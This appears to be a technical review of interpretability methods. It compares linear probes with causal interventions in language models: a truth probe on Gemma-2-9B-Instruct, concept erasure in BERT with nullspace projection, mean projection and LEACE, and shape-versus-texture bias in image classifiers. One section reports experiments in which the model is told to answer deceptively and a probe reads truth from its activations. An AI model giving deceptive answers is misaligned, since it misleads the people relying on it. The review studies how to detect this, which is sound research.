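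On those wrong-word trials, a linear probe on the model's final layer identified the correct word with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. The same kind of probe scored only 0.083 halfway through the model. The 0.739 was the best result from four settings. Accuracy was 0.390 with 512 tokens of filler, and 0.354 and 0.124 in a harder task, where the prompt reassigns one key several times and asks for its first value. All four results are far above chance, but in three of them the probe was wrong most of the time.

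Karim and colleagues describe the correct word as "present but not used". "Present" is well supported, but "not used" is doubtful, because the model computes its scores for the next word from the final layer with only a rescaling and one linear step. If the information about "apple" is there in a linear form, it may well raise the score of "apple", but not enough to beat "banana". In that case the model used the information and something else outweighed it. Testing this would require removing the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the score of "apple" drops.

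Their interventions did not test whether the model used the information that the probe found. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the assignments every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400, so the model can do the task when the evidence is close by. But the restatements supply new copies of the answer, so they don't show what the model did with the old one. The researchers also patched parts of the network with activations from runs with harmless filler. In an instruction-tuned version of the model, patching the most helpful part restored 18% of the correct word's lost lead over its competitor, and patching a part in the last layer made things worse by 20%. This places the problem late in the network.

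### What a truth probe reads and what moves the answer

Tiwari and colleagues did intervene on what their probe reads. They gave the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and probed one layer just before it said "True" or "False". The probe consists of a single direction in the space of activations, and the position of an activation along it separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. To see what the direction is made of, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, here one with 16,384 entries. (Researchers usually call these entries features, but they are directions inside the network and need not match any property of the input.)

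They ranked the entries in two ways. The first ranking measures how closely an entry's direction lines up with the probe's. The second uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes when one nudges the entry's strength slightly. The top 100 entries of the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of entries from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

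| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 entries chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% |
| 16 entries high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 entries most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 entries with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random entries | 0.8% |

Despite its title, *Decodability is Not Causality* describes a probe that did find something causal, since removing the probe's direction flipped nearly a fifth of the answers. The attempt to identify the important entries from the probe's weights alone failed because the probe's output is roughly the sum, over all entries, of each entry's strength times its alignment. An entry with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 contributes 1.5. When the researchers also took strength into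 account, 16 entries had almost the same effect as the whole direction.

Tiwari and colleagues used the gradient ranking to represent what the model is sensitive to, but it did no better than alignment. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while removing an entry is usually a large change. Suppose the model's preference equals an entry's strength up to a ceiling of 1, and the strength is 3. The gradient is zero, because a small change leaves the preference at the ceiling, but removing the entry takes the preference from 1 to 0. Without the ceiling, an entry with a strength of 0.01 has a gradient of 1, but removing it changes the preference by only 0.01. The ranking also ignored the sign of the gradients, so its top 16 could mix entries that favour "True" with entries that favour "False", and the effects of removing them would partly cancel. Because neither ranking tracks the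 effect of removal well, the small overlap between them is weak evidence about how far the probe and the model share entries. The flips are better evidence, though only for this one model, layer and dictionary.

Removing more and more of the entries that ranked high on both lists raised the share of flipped answers to 31% at 96 entries, but the share fell to 10% at 126 because the later removals pushed the answer back the other way. An entry's effect therefore depends on which others have been removed. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results show that the entries affect how readily the model answers "True", but not that they make it honest or deceptive.

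The choice of probe also matters. Tiwari and colleagues set aside a second truth probe, a standard linear classifier, because its most important entries depended on the strength of the training penalty on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above whatever the penalty, but of its top 30 entries without a penalty, 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty and only 4 under a strong one.

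*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) recommends choosing a probe's penalty by how well interventions along the probe's direction work, instead of by how accurately the probe decodes. In a limited sample, even a direction that the network doesn't use will correlate slightly with the target by chance, and without a penalty, a probe can give that direction a large weight because of this correlation. Probes with a penalty came out close to directions that the researchers had fitted by how altering them affected the output.

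## Removing part of speech from BERT

Tiwari and colleagues tested their truth direction by erasing it. Elazar and colleagues had already used this kind of test, called amnesic probing, to study part of speech and four other linguistic properties in BERT. Most of the later argument is about whether any erasure method can remove one property without changing anything else.

### Erasing a property one probe at a time

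BERT's last layer gives each word 768 activations, and a final step turns them into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In the main experiment, Elazar and colleagues left the sentences intact, so BERT had to predict words that were in its input, and it got 94.12% right. They then altered the activations just before the final step and measured the accuracy again.

Their eraser was iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed in *Null It Out* to take gender out of word vectors. It has four steps:

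1. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech from the activations. The probe has 768 weights for each label, and each set of weights defines a direction in the space of activations.
2. Remove those directions. For an activation vector h and a direction w, the new vector is h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w, where w·h means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Now w·h′ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer tell words apart. (The nullspace of w is the set of all vectors for which this product is zero.)
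3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. It usually still beats guessing, because other directions carry some of the same information. Remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe scores within one point of always giving the commonest label.

They used two sets of part-of-speech labels, a fine set of 45 and a coarse set of 12. For the fine set, the procedure ran for 13 rounds and removed 585 directions.

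Deleting enough of a network's activations will hurt its performance on any task, so the experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second attached 32 numbers encoding the word's correct label to each altered activation and retrained only the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage.

The table shows the results. Before any removal, word accuracy was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others, whose data came from a different collection of texts.

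| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After giving labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
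| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Removing fine part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing dependency labels, which record a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, lowered accuracy even more, by 87 points. But that removal took out 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy only about five points less. (The 12.31% that appears twice in the table is a coincidence.) In a second experiment, BERT had to guess hidden words from context, and its accuracy was 4.67% after removing either the dependency labels or the random directions.

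Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern. A probe correctly identified whether a word starts a phrase 85.12% of the time, compared with 59.25% for always giving the most common answer, yet removing this information changed almost nothing. BERT's final step evidently does not need it. Earlier layers may, since in the experiment with hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from one layer at a time did the most harm, though still little, in layers 5 to 7.

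Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. The rank correlation was about 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This is weak evidence, because there are only six properties and the damage depends heavily on how many directions the eraser removed. If we instead measure importance by the difference between each removal and its random control, dependency labels drop from first place to fourth and the correlation rises to about 0.6, although with six properties that could also be chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion.

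The errors on hidden words are stronger evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Removing the coarse labels cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.29% to 16.64%, and on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. After random removal, accuracy on determiners was 83.53%. In some sentences, removing the coarse labels led BERT to predict "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. Losing part-of-speech information would cause this sort of mistake, and general damage would be less likely to.

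The control that gives the labels back is harder to interpret, because it also retrains the final step. Removing fine part of speech left at least 183 dimensions, and a retrained step might learn to identify words from them in a way that the original step could not. A recovery in accuracy therefore shows that the label and the remaining activations together identify the word, but not that the original step failed because it lacked the label. Retraining without the labels would show how much of the recovery comes from retraining alone. A failure to recover is more informative: accuracy reached only 73.78% with dependency labels given back, so removing them must have destroyed other information too.

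### Why nullspace projection removes too much

A probe for a property can use directions other than those that encode it. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. The second is +1 for words about sport and −1 for words about cooking, and the model's output depends only on this number. Half of the nouns have activation (1, 1) and half have (3, −1). Half of the verbs have activation (−1, −1) and half have (−3, 1).

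Here topic and part of speech are unrelated, and the first number alone separates nouns from verbs perfectly. But Elazar and colleagues used a type of probe that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the probe used only the first number, the nearest words would be 1 away from the boundary. If it weights both numbers equally, every word is √2, or about 1.41, away. So the probe learns the direction (1, 1), half of which is topic.

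Removing that direction turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so half of the words lose their topic. The other words become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so a second probe can still do better than guessing. Removing the second probe's direction, (1, −1), turns every word into (0, 0). The model now has to guess, although it never used part of speech.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a general version of this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Such a probe will use unrelated numbers in the activations if they help with the examples nearest the boundary, even when the property's own numbers classify everything correctly, and repeated projection can destroy all the information in the activations. In their tests on three text tasks and a synthetic one, the projection removed more of the information needed for the task when the property correlated more strongly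 with the task, until the classifier was guessing. They name amnesic probing as an affected method. Its random control would not reveal the problem, because a random direction is unlikely to carry much of the topic.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection finds its directions without training a probe. For two labels, the direction w is the average activation for one label minus the average for the other, and the formula for removing it is the same as before. In the example, the nouns average (2, 0) and the verbs (−2, 0), so w is (4, 0). Removing it sets the first number to zero and leaves the topic intact. With more labels, each label i gets a direction wᵢ = uᵢ − uᵣ, where uᵢ is the average activation for that label and uᵣ is the average for all the others. Fine part of speech therefore needs 45 directions instead of 585. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed the method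 in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They found that a single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed other relations between words less. The method's weakness is that a few extreme activations can shift an average.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why averages are enough. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average activation. Many erasers meet this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, by average squared distance. Its formula is

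r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales and rotates the activations so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated. P keeps only the part that varies with the label, and W⁺ reverses the effect of W. The result is the part to subtract from x.

In the example, LEACE leaves the second number, the topic, unchanged and replaces the first number with the value that the second predicts. Words about sport average −1 on the first number and words about cooking average +1, so (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1) and (3, −1) becomes (1, −1). The average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for mean projection, which sets the first number to zero.

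Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three erasers. (Fokkens and Sommerauer had also worked on mean projection.) These are the results for fine part of speech, again with the words visible:

| Eraser | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
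|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.12% | |
| Nullspace projection, Elazar and colleagues | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Nullspace projection, rerun | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |

The measured drop in performance from removing part of speech thus ranges from 23 to 82 points depending on the eraser, even though the model, words and property are the same.

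In the rerun of the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for both fine-grained part-of-speech labels and dependency labels (4.67% against 8.74% for the latter). Only the coarse labels still passed the control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that nullspace projection cannot establish a causal link between the property and the behaviour. They attribute the change from the original result largely to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds the procedure takes (17 here instead of 13).

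However, this control was probably harsher than the treatment. The 765 targeted directions overlapped, and the researchers measured that removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 617. Random directions almost never overlap this much, so removing 765 of them would leave about three of the 768 dimensions. Removing random directions did more damage, but this doesn't show that the targeted directions were no better than random ones, because removing so many directions leaves too little for the comparison to be informative.

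Mean projection and LEACE do not have this problem. Removing 45 random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point, so nearly all of the loss of 23 to 29 points comes from the particular directions removed. After the removal of coarse part of speech, most of the damage again fell on determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, with little or none on nouns and verbs. These results are good evidence that BERT's final step uses something in these directions, mainly for the small grammatical words.

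It is less clear which number to believe. Neither eraser was quite complete. After each, a new probe scored about 16% on the fine labels, while always guessing the most common label would score 13.22%. The smaller loss under LEACE might mean that it did less incidental damage, or that it left more usable information behind. Changing the activations as little as possible is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't guarantee that the change affects only part of speech.

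### Which layer matters

Belrose and colleagues also used BERT to study where part of speech matters in the network. They erased it from one layer at a time, let the later layers run as usual, and measured how well BERT predicted words. With 18 coarse labels, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance.

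Erasing part-of-speech labels with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. With nullspace projection, an older method, the largest effect was in layer 6. Anyone using only nullspace projection would have placed BERT's use of part of speech in the middle of the network.

Yet Elazar and colleagues, using nullspace projection, also found the largest loss in layer 11 when the words were visible. They subtracted the effect of removing the same number of random directions from that layer. Belrose and colleagues' random control removed 18 dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for an eraser that removes 360. The two erasers may therefore give consistent results for layer 11 once we adjust for how many dimensions each removes. When the words were hidden, however, Elazar and colleagues found that coarse part of speech mattered most around layer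 3 and in layer 12, so the location depends on the task as well as on the eraser.

Later layers can recover a property that has been erased from one layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased it from every layer in turn, each time fitting LEACE to activations that the earlier erasures had already altered. They did this in seven larger language models and measured the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with another erasure method, SAL, but stayed at 0.69 with random erasure. They concluded that using SAL alone would have overestimated the models' reliance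 on part of speech.

LEACE probably also overestimates how much some of these models rely on part of speech. A predictor that knows only how common each word is needs 2.66 bits for the text used with the Pythia models. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than that, and the one with 6.9 billion parameters needed 3.57 bits. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model predict worse than word frequencies do, so the erasure must have disrupted the later computation in some other way.

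### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed two standards for such methods. An intervention is complete if it fully removes or changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured.)

To measure completeness and selectivity, they trained separate "validation" probes on data in which the target property and the other property were independent. If the target has two values, its validation probe should give each a probability of 50% after perfect removal. If the probe still gives 90% to "singular", it is 0.4 from the ideal out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Selectivity compares a probe's output for the other property before and after the intervention. If that output moves from 80% to 60%, the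 change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low, so an intervention that did nothing would get no credit for being perfectly selective.

They tested grammatical number in BERT, not part of speech. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular. The target was the number of the subject, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap, here "keys". These are the scores for four methods in BERT's last layer, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability:

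| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection (removes number) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes number) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (swaps singular and plural) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (swaps singular and plural) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as nullspace projection, but pushes each activation to the opposite side of the probes' boundaries instead of removing the directions. FGSM nudges the activations until a nonlinear probe's prediction changes. Increasing the strength of each method made the intervention more complete, but beyond some point it also made it less selective. No method did well on both standards in every layer.

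Canby and colleagues conclude that swapping a property's value is a better test than removing it. One reason they suggest is that every English noun has grammatical number, so an activation with number erased corresponds to no sentence and may be unlike anything that the network or the validation probes have processed. An activation with number swapped corresponds to the same sentence with "boys" instead of "boy". The low completeness of the removal methods may therefore partly reflect probes working on unfamiliar activations, and not only a failure to remove the property.

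They also report that more reliable interventions changed BERT's answers more, and take this as support for their measure. But the comparison somewhat favors swapping the subject's number over removing it. With two candidate verbs, a model that has lost the number should fall to about 50% accuracy, while a model with the wrong number should choose the wrong verb nearly every time. A perfect swap should therefore have about twice the effect of a perfect removal.

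### Whether part of speech can be removed alone

In the example with two numbers, mean projection removed part of speech without changing the topic because the two were unrelated. Suppose instead that three-quarters of the nouns are (1, 1) and the rest (1, −1), while three-quarters of the verbs are (−1, −1) and the rest (−1, 1). The second number, the topic, then averages +0.5 for nouns and −0.5 for verbs. By Belrose and colleagues' theorem, a linear probe can beat guessing unless those averages are equal, so any complete linear eraser has to change the topic number. LEACE lowers it by 0.5 for every noun and raises it by 0.5 for every verb, so a noun about sport goes from 1 to 0.5 and a verb about sport from 1 to 1.5. A model that used only the topic number could give different outputs afterwards, and amnesic probing would count this as reliance on part of speech.

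The alternative is to set the first number to zero and leave the second alone. That is perfectly selective, but a probe could still predict the part of speech from the topic three times out of four. Some of the conflict between completeness and selectivity therefore comes from the data, and a better eraser could not remove it.

In BERT, the most important correlate of part of speech is the word itself. "The" is always a determiner, so an activation that identifies the word also identifies its part of speech. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase the coarse part-of-speech labels, BERT still named 90.18% of the visible words correctly, and a reader with a dictionary could have recovered most of the labels from its answers. LEACE had hidden the information from linear probes but had not removed it. Similarly, after Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of projection to remove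 gender from word vectors, a linear classifier was at chance, but a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Removing part of speech from BERT completely would mean removing the identity of most words, which BERT must produce to do the task.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that if removing property A and removing property B have the same effect on behaviour, the experiment can't show which one the model uses. Elazar and colleagues came close to this problem when they erased Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary word labels, which did more damage than removing random directions but less than erasing real linguistic properties. They attributed the damage to the loss of word identity and argued that it has little bearing on whether the other removals are valid. But since word identity and part of speech overlap so much, some of the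 damage from removing part of speech may have the same cause.

In defense of the method, Elazar and colleagues describe what they removed as only an approximation to the abstract property, and say that researchers can substitute better erasers as they appear. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues go further and recommend keeping amnesic probing, with mean projection first, LEACE as a check, and the two controls every time. This procedure deals well with incidental damage, but not with correlations in the language itself.

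Linear erasure can also be defended as the right kind for the last layer. Canby and colleagues note that a network must make whatever distinguishes its outputs linearly readable by that point, so information that only a nonlinear probe could find may not matter to the final step. This defence does not extend to earlier layers, whose output still passes through many nonlinear operations. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no eraser could make a property unrecoverable by every nonlinear method without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

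Canby and colleagues also object that Kumar and colleagues tested whether someone could retrain a network to use the property after its removal, whereas causal probing concerns what a fixed network already does. They add that the evidence covered only linear removal, and that swapping methods did much better. The second point is fair, but the first misses part of the criticism, because in the example with two numbers, nullspace projection destroys the topic that the model uses even though nobody retrains it.

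Swapping is also harder to apply to part of speech than to grammatical number. "Boy" has the plural "boys", but "the" has no verb form. A researcher with 45 labels would also have to choose which of the other 44 should replace the real one, and each choice could give a different measure of how much BERT relies on part of speech.

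## Shape and texture in image classifiers

To test whether BERT uses part of speech, researchers had to edit its activations, and it was hard to tell what else each edit had changed. With an image classifier, they can edit the picture itself and see the result. The best-studied pair of cues is an object's shape and its surface texture. These nearly always agree in photographs, where cat-shaped things have cat fur, for example, so a classifier could label most photographs correctly using either one.

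### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, boat and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, while the texture for an object with no distinctive surface, such as a bottle, was a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture categories were the same.

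Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect patterns by sliding small filters across a picture, classified the images. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The researchers mapped those labels to the 16 categories and used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. Ten people classified the same images. They saw each image for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told beforehand that there was no right or wrong answer.

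The score for each network or person ignores answers that match neither category:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When people looked at a cat with elephant skin, they nearly always answered "cat", while most of the networks' scored answers were "elephant".

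Geirhos and colleagues first tried suppressing texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings of edges. But a line drawing is so unlike a photograph that a network might fail on it whichever cue it normally uses. The researchers therefore turned to conflict images, which look more like natural pictures.

The bias toward texture comes largely from training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Networks that could only combine evidence from 33 × 33-pixel patches of 224-pixel-wide images included the right label in their top five guesses 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.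 Small patches are therefore enough for most of the task, but this doesn't show that the unrestricted network relies on them.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar result without paintings. They randomly distorted the colours of the training photographs, blurred them, added noise and cropped them less severely. Together with longer training, these changes raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

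### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Hermann and colleagues also reported how often each network, including three versions of ResNet-50, gave the shape answer and the texture answer. The first version learned to classify ImageNet in the usual way. The second learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated, and then the researchers trained only its final part to classify ImageNet. The third learned to classify from photographs with altered colours and blurring.

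| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Rotation first | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet labels, altered photographs | 23.1% | 34.0% | 42.9% | 40.4% |

When a network learned rotation first, its shape bias rose by ten points, but it gave the shape answer hardly any more often. The score rose mainly because the network had become worse at recognising textures. Altering the photographs, by contrast, made the network better at recognising shapes. The score alone doesn't distinguish these two changes.

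Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same objection with a simpler example. A network that gives the shape answer 8% of the time and the texture answer 2% of the time has a shape bias of 8/10, or 80%. A network that gives them 80% and 20% of the time has the same shape bias, although it recognises both cues far better.

They also object to the benchmark discarding labels outside its categories. If a network's top choices for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and only "cat" and "dog" are on the list, the benchmark records "cat". Averaged over many CNNs, the correct shape was the top choice 4% of the time and the correct texture 21% of the time when all labels competed. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. A shape bias computed from these averages would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the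 restricted list. Restricting the labels makes the comparison with people fairer, since they also chose from 16 categories, but it means that part of the score comes from answers the network would not otherwise have given.

### Flaws in the images

Burgert and colleagues, who proposed suppression as an alternative, make three criticisms of the conflict images and the way people classified them. One is that the textures contain other cues. A picture crowded with bottles contains the outlines of bottles, and most textures also have colour. A network that answers "bottle" when shown a cat made of bottles may be responding to small shapes.

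They also point out that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. A network that gave both cues equal weight and added up evidence from every part of the picture would therefore follow the texture. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which they filled an object's silhouette with another category's texture and left the background white. The CNNs' texture bias was less pronounced on these images. The researchers thought the control hard to interpret, because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in it, but the result is what one would expect if the painted background had inflated the bias.

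The last complaint is that the 16 icons showed object outlines, which may have biased people towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues had asked another group to ignore shape and answer by texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. That could mean that people find shape hard to ignore, or that the icons kept drawing their attention to it. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead of icons in their own study, but they did not repeat the conflict test, so whether the icons contributed to the bias is still an open question.

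Kim and colleagues tested whether each cue contains some of the other. They compared how well many networks recognised each category's shape in the conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. Performance on the conflict images correlated with performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so style transfer seems to preserve local contours better than overall form. Recognition of the textures also correlated with recognition of the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contain some shape.

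The conflict images also mix shape and texture unevenly. In one, an elephant texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. To measure how common such problems are, Kim and colleagues asked people to name the cues in these images and in a new set of 6,000. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance.

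| Images | Shape named correctly | Texture named correctly | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict images | 78% | 42% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| New images | 99% | 87% | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Part of the gap may arise because people had to name both cues in each conflict image but only one in each new image. The low agreement on texture is still a serious problem for a test that counts texture answers.

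The cues are also hard to balance. People named the shape in a conflict image more often than the texture (78% against 42%), while the CNNs named the texture more often (30% against 20% on the restricted list). The same pictures therefore have a strong shape cue for people and a strong texture cue for networks. A mixture of cues is unlikely to be even for both, and one that was even for a particular network would, by construction, hide that network's bias.

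Each of the new images has only one cue, either white contours on a black background or rearranged patches from inside an object. The contours come from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and the patches from ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. Kim and colleagues score a network on each image by the reciprocal of the rank it gives the correct label among all its labels, so first place scores 1 and hundredth place 1/100. They average these scores separately for shape and texture, then calculate a preference from the two averages. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

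Because the images contain no conflict, this tests how well a network can recognise things from one cue alone. It also compares recognising hourglasses from outlines with recognising strawberries from patches, so the result depends on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues included less distinctive categories, the preference scores were mixed, even for networks whose training strongly encouraged the use of shape.

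Their evidence that the new benchmark is more accurate is also partly circular. They took four families of training methods that they expected to increase reliance on shape and checked whether each raised the shape preference. All four did on the new images, but only two produced a statistically significant change on the conflict images. This supports the new benchmark only if the expectations were right, and one purpose of such a benchmark is to test such expectations.

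### Shape remains readable when texture wins

A network might classify by texture because it does not represent shape, or because it represents shape but gives texture more weight. Hermann and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish these cases. They froze networks trained on ImageNet, ran them on the conflict images, and trained one probe to predict the shape's category and another to predict the texture's. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

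In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, but this version of AlexNet still gave the texture answer more often, with a shape bias of 37.5%. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the probes identified the texture 80.9% of the time and the shape 66.2%. Accuracy on shape fell in the last stages of both networks, which Hermann and colleagues take as a sign that the classification layers remove information about shape. A later study by Islam and colleagues (2021) also supports the view that shape can remain encoded without determining the answer.

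These results make it unlikely that the networks fail to detect shape, but they don't show that the networks ignore it. A network might add up evidence, as in the weighted sum of cues A and B, so that texture determines the answer whenever the two conflict, but shape still determines it when something hides the cat's fur. Probes and conflict images can't distinguish this network from one that gives shape no weight.

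### Removing one cue at a time

Two networks can follow the same cue when cues conflict but lose different amounts of accuracy when it is removed, as the hand-made rules "B only" and "B with backup" do. Burgert and colleagues set out to measure that loss in real networks.

They took 50 ordinary photographs from each of 16 categories and degraded one cue at a time. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths out fine detail but keeps strong edges. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They suppressed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people also classified the photographs, each seeing only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on the degraded photographs as a percentage of accuracy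 on the originals.

| Classifier | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks like the basic ResNet-50 classify images by texture, but the ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when texture was smoothed and just over a quarter when local shape was disrupted. Modern training, which ran longer and altered the photographs in more varied ways, made the same architecture far less fragile. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, was closest to people.

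A network could have this profile and still follow texture when shape and texture conflict, so the result doesn't contradict the conflict test. Burgert and colleagues go further and conclude that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Several features of the experiment make this conclusion harder to accept.

First, the treatments differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each one left, using image statistics such as local contrast and the similarity of edges. At almost the same settings as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle left all of the texture but only 18% of the shape. The network may have kept most of its accuracy under the filter because about half of the texture remained.

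Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying only the grid lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% of its original level, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The researchers rightly say that the lines do not explain the whole effect, but the lines alone caused nearly half of the loss at both sizes. Because the lines also interrupt some real contours, not all of the loss they cause is an artefact.

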